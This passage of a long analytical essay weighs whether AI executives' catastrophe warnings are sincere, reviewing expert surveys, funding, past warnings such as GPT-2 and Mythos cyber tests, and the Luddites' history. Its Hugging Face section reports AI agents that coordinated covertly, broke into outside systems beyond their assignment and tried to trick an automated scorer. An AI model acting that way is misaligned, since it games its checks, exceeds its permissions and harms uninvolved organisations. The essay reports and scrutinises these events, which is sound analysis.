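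The 5 per cent estimate covers more than extinction, because "disempowerment" includes a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines that left out this distinction and announced a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. People asked about disaster from losing control of AI gave a higher median than people asked about disaster from advances in AI generally, though the first risk is part of the second and so can't be more likely. Each question went to a different group, which might explain part of the gap.

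Other answers depended more on how the question was asked. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, but gave the same odds for all human jobs only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. In the same project, people with strong forecasting records put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while AI experts put it at 3 per cent.

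The other worry is that frightened people were more likely to reply. In the general question, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If nobody who ignored the invitation would have agreed with them, they would make up only about 9 per cent of the researchers invited (58 per cent of the 15 per cent who replied). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent on the extinction questions, which is a good reason to doubt anything close to that extreme case. Self-selected groups can still answer very differently. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a talk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5 per cent before it started, on a slightly altered version of the question.

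The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, weren't neutral either, since both support work on existential risk. The published paper's acknowledgements include Alexander under his legal name, Scott Siskind. AI Impacts replies that it had little reason to please its funders because money for such work is easy to find. It also says it spent much of the funding on paying respondents, which should have brought in people with no interest in the subject.

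O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reached a very different conclusion by asking a different question. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to answer a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of the number invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, 11 per cent malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation.

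They object that Grace and colleagues treated researchers as able to predict the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how unsure the researchers are. That is a fair criticism of the exact numbers, but both results can be true. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of disaster in the distant future may well be more worried about misinformation now. Among Grace's own respondents, 86 per cent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other danger on the list.

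Alexander is right that the fear extends well beyond people who sell AI, but "just as concerned" goes too far. Half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of advances in AI causing a catastrophe at 5 per cent or less, with no deadline, while Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Critics can also point out that 55 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked thought people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

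One possible reason for the difference is that people at the companies know more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, so the survey doesn't show that learning about it makes people afraid. Alexander guesses that researchers are more worried now than in 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, though people can want that without fearing extinction.

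### What Amodei said before he had a company

On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a discussion of how to make AI safe that fills 62 pages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and according to Alexander, Amodei did not work in technology. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped to get companies to cooperate. He feared that they would otherwise neglect safety in a race to build powerful AI first.

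Alexander's best argument is that Amodei can't have invented the fear to sell Anthropic's products, because he already held it about eight years before Anthropic was founded. The argument doesn't show that every executive is equally sincere, or that Amodei's business has had no effect on what he says now.

Critics can cite the same history. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley suggested that AI labs might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Sacks would call that a cartel. Amodei's interest in such plans before he ran a company is evidence that he believes in them, but the labs could still use a coalition to protect themselves from competition.

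Hedley later told *The New Yorker*, in a passage Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, didn't see how the plan would help the company beat its rivals. Brockman kept asking how to raise more money, and "How do we win?" If Hedley remembers this correctly, the executive who cared most about winning saw no commercial advantage in Amodei's plan.

A critic can explain how fear could become good business without claiming that anyone is lying. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to start AI companies, and investors looking for enormous returns are more likely to fund them. After a few years, the richest AI companies may be run by people who sincerely believe that AI is extremely powerful and dangerous.

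### Whether it would make a good plot

Alexander's third argument, that a plot would be "incredibly dumb", depends on whether the warnings help the companies. AI shares fell during the alarm of September 2026, though talk of dangerously powerful AI may impress some investors. The trade site ContentGrip, in *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, treated Coxon's resignation as a publicity problem for Anthropic, made worse by colleagues who agreed with him. Coxon had criticized both Anthropic and OpenAI, writing that neither was "acting responsibly".

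One bad month doesn't settle whether companies gain from these warnings. Shares fall for many reasons, and years of milder warnings may have helped companies raise money even if the strongest one hurt them. Nobody seems to have measured this, for example by comparing what investors paid for similar companies whose leaders did and did not warn of catastrophe. Companies also carry out foolish plans, so there could be a plot even if it would be foolish.

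The claim about rules is easier to check, at least in principle. Alexander has estimated that safety rules add no more than 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, according to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to one of his earlier essays. That average can hide a large burden on small companies. If tests and paperwork cost $1.5 million regardless of the size of the training run, they add 1.5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run but more than double the cost of a $1 million one. Exempting smaller runs, as California's SB 1047 would have done, mostly avoids this problem.

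Richard Ngo, a researcher who used to work at OpenAI and is himself concerned about AI, wrote in a comment on the essay *AI regulation is unsafe* that people who want regulation to prevent extinction had not thought much about how regulatory capture might get in the way. A captured regulator could approve whatever the largest companies wanted to build, which is the outcome these supporters of regulation fear most.

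### Coxon's shares and his publicist

Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of his shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop*. Even Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, which mocked his interviews, repeated that he would not profit if his warning made Anthropic more valuable. Both articles rely on Coxon's own account, but he was speaking on the record about terms that Anthropic could contradict. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars, though Axios gave no figure.

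If Coxon had only wanted to promote the company, he would have done better to wait two months, which is good but imperfect evidence that he meant what he wrote. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if frightening talk raised the value of the whole industry, and lose if it led governments to slow AI down. He also became famous overnight, which can be worth money.

Pirate Wires, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 that a public relations firm had helped Coxon. This could partly explain why his post spread so widely, but it is not evidence about what he believes. It would also matter who paid the firm and when it started work. If Coxon hired it to deal with reporters after the post spread, that would be normal. If a campaign group or a rival company paid for it beforehand, that would give some support to Sacks's suggestion that the resignation was "orchestrated".

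### Money on both sides

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's count of more than $1 billion in gifts for work on existential risk is the largest figure critics use. Besides Dustin Moskovitz, the donors Roytburg lists are Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested in Anthropic in its early years, as did Bankman-Fried's companies. These investments support the critics' case better than the size of the total does, because some of the people who paid for work on the danger also owned part of a company that might profit from it.

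It is still only a possible motive. Tallinn and Moskovitz were funding this work before Anthropic existed, and some of their money went to groups that want to stop companies like Anthropic from building more powerful AI. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it believes technology has "drastically improved human well-being" and that it wants to manage AI's risks so that people can enjoy its benefits. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2024 Annual Report* (2026) calls the field "underfunded", but an organisation that hopes to expand its grants has a reason to think so. At its August 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $1 billion of revenue in less than six days.

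People who call the fear a panic have money at stake too. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, and Andreessen's firm both invest in technology start-ups, and Huang and LeCun run companies. If a financial interest is enough reason to dismiss a warning, these people's reassurances should also be dismissed.

The industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports candidates who want light national rules for AI instead of separate state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger safeguards. These sums are not directly comparable with Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion, which built up over many years and paid for laboratory research as well as campaigning.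 But they are evidence against a single industry plot for regulation, since Brockman and Anthropic have funded opposing sides.

AI ethics critics have much less money at stake. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna earn something from *The AI Con*, as Yudkowsky does from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares. Reputation probably matters more to all of them. A scholar who has spent years calling AI overhyped, or predicting that it will kill everyone, would be embarrassed to be wrong. Academics' commitments also shape how they present results. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, describe their 3 per cent figure as "a corrective" to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks.

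### What a manufactured alarm would leave behind

Internal papers released through lawsuits and leaks show that scientists and executives at American tobacco companies accepted evidence about smoking that the companies publicly disputed. The equivalent for AI would be messages in which executives who warn of catastrophe tell one another that the danger is negligible, or tell their staff to sound frightened before a share sale. Payments to supposedly independent scientists to make particular statements would also count, as would testimony from a former employee who owned no shares in the company that the fear inside it was an act.

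Neither Sacks nor the ethics critics have produced anything like this. Their evidence is about who might benefit, who gave money and when the warnings came, and it would look much the same if the warnings were sincere.

Accounts from former employees point the other way. In the post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, they are playing down the danger in public. He is one witness, but Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic are afraid. Private messages would be better evidence than memory, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal some.

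## How warnings dismissed as hype have turned out

A sincere warning can still be wrong. Nobody can yet tell whether the warnings about extinction are right, but some narrower warnings, about particular AI systems or years, are old enough to check.

Believers and sceptics could each list only the warnings that support their view, so a fair comparison needs a rule for choosing cases. A case should count if the warning was public and dated, somebody else publicly dismissed that kind of warning as hype, panic or marketing, and enough has happened since to judge between them. This rule leaves out Jacob Coxon's warning about 2030 and Dario Amodei's about rogue swarms, because their deadlines haven't passed. It also means looking hard for failed warnings, which are easy to miss because people rarely bring up their own.

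### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", including fake news, spam and messages that impersonate someone. Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the post.

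OpenAI hedged more than most people remember. It called its decision not to release GPT-2 an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Even on popular subjects, GPT-2 wrote reasonable text only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Journalists still wrote that AI research was becoming "too dangerous to release", according to The Gradient, an online magazine that published an appeal to OpenAI to release the model.

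KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discusses accusations that OpenAI was seeking hype. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused the company on Twitter of hyping its work and spreading fear. Yann LeCun pointed out that any new person might also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected that the company had hinted at danger without backing it up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

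OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, several outside researchers had reproduced the work in whole or in part, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Two researchers from Brown University had published a model of the full size in August.

With the November release, OpenAI reported what it and its partners had learned. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, a version half its size 6.72, and one about a quarter of its size 6.07. A team at the Middlebury Institute tested four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism, and showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI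 had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing.

The critics were therefore mostly right about this model. GPT-2 could do roughly what OpenAI said. The KDnuggets author, a former OpenAI intern, remembered searching a 2016 system's output for one plausible sentence and was "pretty shocked" by how well GPT-2 wrote. But the feared abuse did not appear, even after outsiders had put a full-sized copy online. OpenAI admitted that it could not see every misuse, and nine months is a short time. It also expected more misuse once such models wrote more reliably, and that prediction has held up better. In May 2024 it announced that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its newer models, though none had gained much of an audience by using them.

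### Two deadlines for powerful AI

A much worse failure dates from November 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a founder of AI research, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. It would then teach itself, reach genius level within months, and keep improving. Once computers had control, people might never get it back, and with luck the machines "might decide to keep us as pets".

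Apart from its deadline, Minsky's prediction in *Life* is close to what concerned researchers say now. Colleagues told the magazine that he was optimistic and that 15 years was more likely. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI researchers had badly overestimated their progress. Minsky's deadline passed in 1978 and his colleagues' in 1985 without the machine they had predicted. Minsky later insisted that *Life* had misquoted him.

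Hardly anybody in 1970 was more of an insider than Minsky, so this interview is a reason to doubt that insiders always know best. He was generalising from programs that stacked toy blocks and solved school algebra problems. Today's forecasters have far more capable systems to measure, but they too have to guess how much those systems still lack.

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In their story, AI overtakes the best human programmers early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Ali Farhadi, Etzioni's successor at the Allen Institute, told the *New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence.

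By November 2025 Kokotajlo was writing that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030", though he was very uncertain. He added that even when they published, the authors had expected it to take longer than 2027. The correction was honest, but it makes the title look like a poor guide to what they believed, and far more people saw the title than the correction. *AI 2027* meets the rule only in part, because the main events it describes are still in the future. If the acceleration that Amodei reported in September 2026 continues, Kokotajlo may have postponed his date too soon.

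### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. It said that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, security flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, and that some were decades old. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that Anthropic promised not to release the model to the public. Instead, it let technology companies use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own products.

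David Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering for commercial advantage since the previous October. The journalist Tom Quinn called Anthropic's Mythos model "much-hyped" and thought it was not yet clear whether it was the fundamental threat to cybersecurity that the company described. Some of the talk about Mythos was exaggerated. In June, after a report that it had found weaknesses in classified American systems, people asked the cyber analyst Shoshanna Cox how she knew it hadn't hacked the National Security Agency. Cox joked that the model would first have to drive to the agency's headquarters and park, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

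The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that does not sell AI models, tested Mythos within days of the announcement and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos completed the takeover in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

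The institute cautioned that it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network, because The Last Ones had weak security, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Quinn's scepticism was based largely on this limitation, and it was reasonable in April.

Dismissing the warnings as hype became harder as the year went on. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos then solved Cooling Tower, a second range that the first version had failed to solve. The institute also spent five months building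 Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
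| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten or twelve attempts is a small sample, but the December result is hard to explain by luck. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

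Some of April's caveats still applied. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The tests therefore answer half of Quinn's question by showing that OpenAI's newest models can break into a hardened network, but the institute has yet to show that they can do it while people are trying to stop them.

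The institute had itself underestimated the pace. It tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can finish alone, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The change raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend too. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that this might be a new trend or a single jump.

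Anthropic's claim that its model was unusually good at hacking has held up well. Its claim that a public release would have been dangerous is much harder to judge, because the company restricted access and the institute's tests did not check the thousands of flaws. The results don't settle Sacks's charge about motive, but they count against the idea that Anthropic made up the ability in order to sell it.

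### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the October 2025 essay that Sacks called fear-mongering, Clark warned that training can give a system aims its makers never intended. His warning was less specific than Anthropic's about Mythos, because he gave no date and did not mention hacking, but the events of July 2026 are directly relevant to it.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were taking part in a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done and why: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control.

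Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been communicating with each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them, which seems to have been a stronger motive than stealing the answers. Some noted that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway.

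In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt added in his own summary that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They also gained nothing, because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer did not carry out the check they were working hard to beat. OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and illustrates it with the same boat race that Clark used.

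The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and so much material that they relied on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read most of it. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, but the investigators wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work but no payment.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Many people took that as advertising. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a user of the social network Bluesky who called such reports "basically a marketing pitch". Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, told Straight Arrow that the publicity was "a little too clean", because it let OpenAI show off a frightening ability while appearing responsible.

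This is a plausible account of how OpenAI presented the break-in, but the claim that OpenAI staged it fits the facts badly. Alderson points out in *The first known runaway AI agent* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Platformer's Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, notes that OpenAI failed to notice the break-in for several days and that the police became involved. Kahn reported that some of OpenAI's largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, which is a lot for an AI company to give up for publicity.

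Other organisations have seen similar behaviour. According to Futrelle, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that in a test the institute conducted on 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Most of those runs used an Anthropic model and some used an OpenAI model. The institute urged caution in interpreting the incident, but as a British government body it had no obvious reason to stage it.

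The security researcher Marcus Hutchins made a stronger criticism, calling OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" and saying that the real story was a company being "completely reckless" with its models. OpenAI's later disclosures largely support him. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such signs. Hutchins's criticism depends on the agents' abilities being real, since a harmless model would not need to be guarded so closely.

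### Comparing the dismissals with the outcomes

| Warning | Dismissal | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1970: human-level AI by 1978, then perhaps a loss of control | Dreyfus: the field overestimates its progress | Wrong |
| OpenAI, 2019: people could use GPT-2 for fake news and spam | Hype, or too much fanfare | Convincing text, but no strong evidence of misuse in nine months |
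| *AI 2027*, April 2025: superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Farhadi: not grounded in scientific evidence | Kokotajlo moved his date to around 2030; still untested |
| Clark, October 2025: training can produce aims nobody intended | Sacks: fear-mongering | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to beat a test |
| Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos is exceptionally good at hacking | "Much-hyped" | Government tests found a clear advance, and newer models went further |

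Five hand-picked cases can't give a success rate, and another author could find five others that fit the rule. The two most recent warnings, about what AI can do and how it behaves, proved correct within a year. That was sooner than critics expected and, for hacking, sooner than the government's own testers expected. Warnings about harm have a weaker record. Few people misused GPT-2, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained only limited private data. Long-range predictions of when human-level AI would arrive did worst, so a critic who doubts a particular year has better precedents than one who says that AI cannot do something.

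None of these cases tests the fear of extinction. The Hugging Face attack supports the second step of the concerned researchers' argument, that training can produce unintended aims, but the agents were trying to pass a test, not gain power. It is also slightly reassuring about the last step, whether people could regain control, because OpenAI did stop the agents. It began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, eight days after the attack began.

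## What the Luddites wanted, and how historians changed their view

The original Luddites were English textile workers who used machines every day and were mostly selective about which ones they broke. Whether they were wrong about what machines would do to them depends on the trade and how many decades one counts. Yet people who call a worried AI researcher a Luddite usually mean that the researcher hates technology and will turn out to be wrong.

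The Luddites claimed to serve a General or King Ludd. In December 1811, a Nottingham newspaper printed a story that a young man called Ned Ludd had smashed two knitting frames in a rage in 1779. Nobody has found independent evidence that he existed.

These years were hard even for people whose jobs were not threatened by machines. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and government orders against trade with France and its allies had closed many foreign markets. After several wet summers, wheat in May 1812 cost twice its average price in the 1790s, as Navickas reports in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*. In *Writings of the Luddites* (2004), an edition of their letters, the literary scholar Kevin Binfield argues that machines were the easiest threat for the workers to attack, but not the main one.

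### Nottinghamshire: old frames and bad stockings

The knitting frame was more than two hundred years old in 1811. Framework knitters, also called stockingers, worked it by hand, often at home, and most of them rented it from a hosier, a merchant who dealt in stockings. A hosier could therefore leave a knitter with less money by cutting the rate for the work, raising the rent, or paying in goods.

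In February 1811 knitters broke into workshops and removed the wires that the frames needed to work, which did little lasting damage. On 11 March, after a peaceful gathering in Nottingham, they smashed frames in the nearby village of Arnold. According to Binfield, they had two grievances. Some hosiers used wide frames to make large pieces of knitted material, which workers cut up and sewed into cheap stockings that ruined the trade's reputation. A proper stocking came off the frame in one piece. Hosiers also employed "colts", people who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. The knitters wanted "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price", in the words of a Luddite song quoted in Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*.

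On 1 January 1812 someone at "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" issued a declaration in the style of a legal notice. The text, in Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, claims that a charter from Charles II allowed the knitters to destroy frames that made goods "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner". It declares a 1788 law against frame-breaking void on the grounds that Parliament had passed it under false pretences. It threatens only frames that made certain "spurious articles", frames whose owners paid less than the prices agreed in 1809 and 1810, and frames whose workers were not paid in coin.

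A Nottingham magistrate who was trying to stop the attacks described them in much the same way in a letter of February 1812, included in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*. In many places a fifth of the knitters had been out of work before the trouble began, and some hosiers had used this to pay less and undersell the others. The frame-breakers targeted those hosiers, as well as frames "made wider than the old ones". They seldom stole anything, and when one of them took some cloth at Clifton, the others sent it back the next day.

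He also admitted that he could trace no motive for some attacks. One of these may have been the raid on George Ball, a knitter at Lenton, in January 1812. Masked men with pistols and hammers beat him and broke five frames, although his workmen certified that all five were working at the full price. The Luddites did not always follow their own rules about which frames to break.

### Yorkshire: the croppers

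New machines were the main grievance in the West Riding of Yorkshire. Croppers finished woollen cloth by cutting its raised surface smooth with hand shears that weighed 40 or 50 pounds. They were skilled, well organised and hard to replace. Two machines threatened them: the gig mill, which raised the surface of the cloth, and the shearing frame, which did the cutting, though less well than a good cropper. A law against gig mills dated from the reign of Edward VI in the sixteenth century. Croppers had petitioned Parliament to enforce the old laws of the woollen trade, but in 1809 Parliament repealed them. Yorkshire had largely accepted carding and spinning machines, which did not do the croppers' work.

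Binfield's collection includes an 1812 letter to a Mr Smith, who owned shearing frames near Huddersfield. The writer, who signed as Ned Ludd's clerk, warned him to take the frames down, or 300 men would come and burn his buildings. The writer said the men would lay down their arms when Parliament repealed the law for hanging frame-breakers and put down "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality", meaning machinery that harmed ordinary people, rather than machinery in general.

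The threats were serious. On the night of 11 April a large armed party attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where soldiers and workmen shot two of them dead. On 28 April George Mellor, a young cropper, and several others ambushed the mill owner William Horsfall on the road over Crosland Moor and killed him. Luddites in the district also raided houses for guns. The Luddites lost support after the murder, and by the next winter the movement in Yorkshire was over.

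### Lancashire: the weavers

The cotton weavers around Manchester worked on handlooms at home and feared the steam-powered loom. Weaving was easy to learn, so the weavers, unlike the knitters, could not rely on apprenticeship rules. They wanted Parliament to set a minimum wage, but it rejected a bill for one in 1808. In 1811 they petitioned again, with 40,000 signatures from Manchester and 30,000 from Scotland, according to E. P. Thompson's chapter on the Luddites, published in French as Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Une armée de justiciers*.

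Power looms stood in large factories, so breaking them took a crowd, and hungry people were easy to gather. On 20 April 1812 several thousand people attacked Burton's mill at Middleton, and its defenders killed four of them. The crowd came back the next day and burned down one owner's house. At Westhoughton rioters waited until the soldiers had gone, then set fire to the mill. History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur* reprints a nineteenth-century account of both attacks.

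In 1808 the weavers of Royton, near Manchester, published a handbill that blamed the war, rather than the looms, for their distress and advised other workers to stay within the law. In 1778–80, rioters in Lancashire spared spinning machines with 24 spindles or fewer, which fitted in a cottage, and destroyed the larger ones, which only a factory could use. In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) took this as evidence that the rioters objected less to the machines than to who would own them.

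### Soldiers, a hanging law and York

Hobsbawm put the government force sent against the Luddites at 12,000 men. *The Battle Against the Luddites*, a forum post from The Napoleonic Wars, gives a total of 12,800: 7,000 under General Maitland, 4,000 in the Midlands and 1,800 in the West Riding. Either figure is larger than the army Wellington took to Portugal in 1808. But by 1812 his army was several times bigger, so the common claim that Britain had more soldiers fighting the Luddites than fighting Napoleon is false.

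The government also wanted to hang frame-breakers, who until then had faced up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. Its bill went through the Commons between 14 and 20 February 1812, according to a note to Scriptorium's *222—to Samuel Rogers*, one of Lord Byron's letters. Byron, who was 24 and had just come from Nottinghamshire, made his first speech in the Lords when they debated the bill on 27 February. Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, gives the speech in full. Byron said that "nothing but absolute want" could have driven honest people to riot, though he did not defend the riots. He called the cheap work from the new frames unfit for the home market, and mocked the soldiers for marching from village to village and arriving in time to collect the broken pieces. He said a court would need "Twelve Butchers for a Jury" to convict a starving man under such a law.

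Byron also objected on practical grounds, saying that people who would not inform on their accomplices when the penalty was transportation would hardly do so when it was death. Lord Holland argued that harsher penalties make offenders harder to catch and convict, and said the prospect of this law had already had that effect. Lord Grenville said nobody had used the existing law in twenty years. They lost the vote to delay the bill, 32 to 17, and it became law on 20 March.

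The best-known executions were not carried out under the Act, which covered only stocking and lace frames. In January 1813 a special court at York tried 64 people from the Yorkshire disturbances. Three of them, Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith, were hanged on 8 January for Horsfall's murder, as Luddite Bicentenary's *The execution of George Mellor, William Thorpe & Thomas Smith* (2013) recounts. The next day eight croppers, aged 22 to 32, went on trial for the attack on Rawfolds, and the jury convicted five, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *The trial of the men accused of attacking Rawfolds Mill* (2013). Ten more men were sentenced to death for robbery or housebreaking, some of them for stealing only guns. One of these ten was transported for life instead after the jury asked for mercy, and the other 14 condemned men were hanged on 16 January. This brought the total to 17, though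 some accounts give 14 because they leave out the three men hanged on 8 January.

Force helped end the movement, but Binfield also credits cheaper food, some wage concessions, and the government's decision in 1812 to drop the orders that had closed foreign markets. Frame-breaking returned to the Midlands in 1814 and again in 1816.

### How the name became an insult

Many of the Luddites' opponents thought them mistaken as well as criminal. In the Lords debate, the Lord Chancellor blamed the outrages on a "mistaken notion" that better machinery hurt the workers, and said that it helped them. The Earl of Lauderdale opposed the hanging bill but agreed about machinery, saying that every improvement in it soon led to more demand for labour. At York, the judge, Baron Thomson, told the condemned men that "a grosser delusion never could be entertained", according to Luddite Bicentenary's *Baron Thomson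 passes sentence on the convicted Luddites* (2013).

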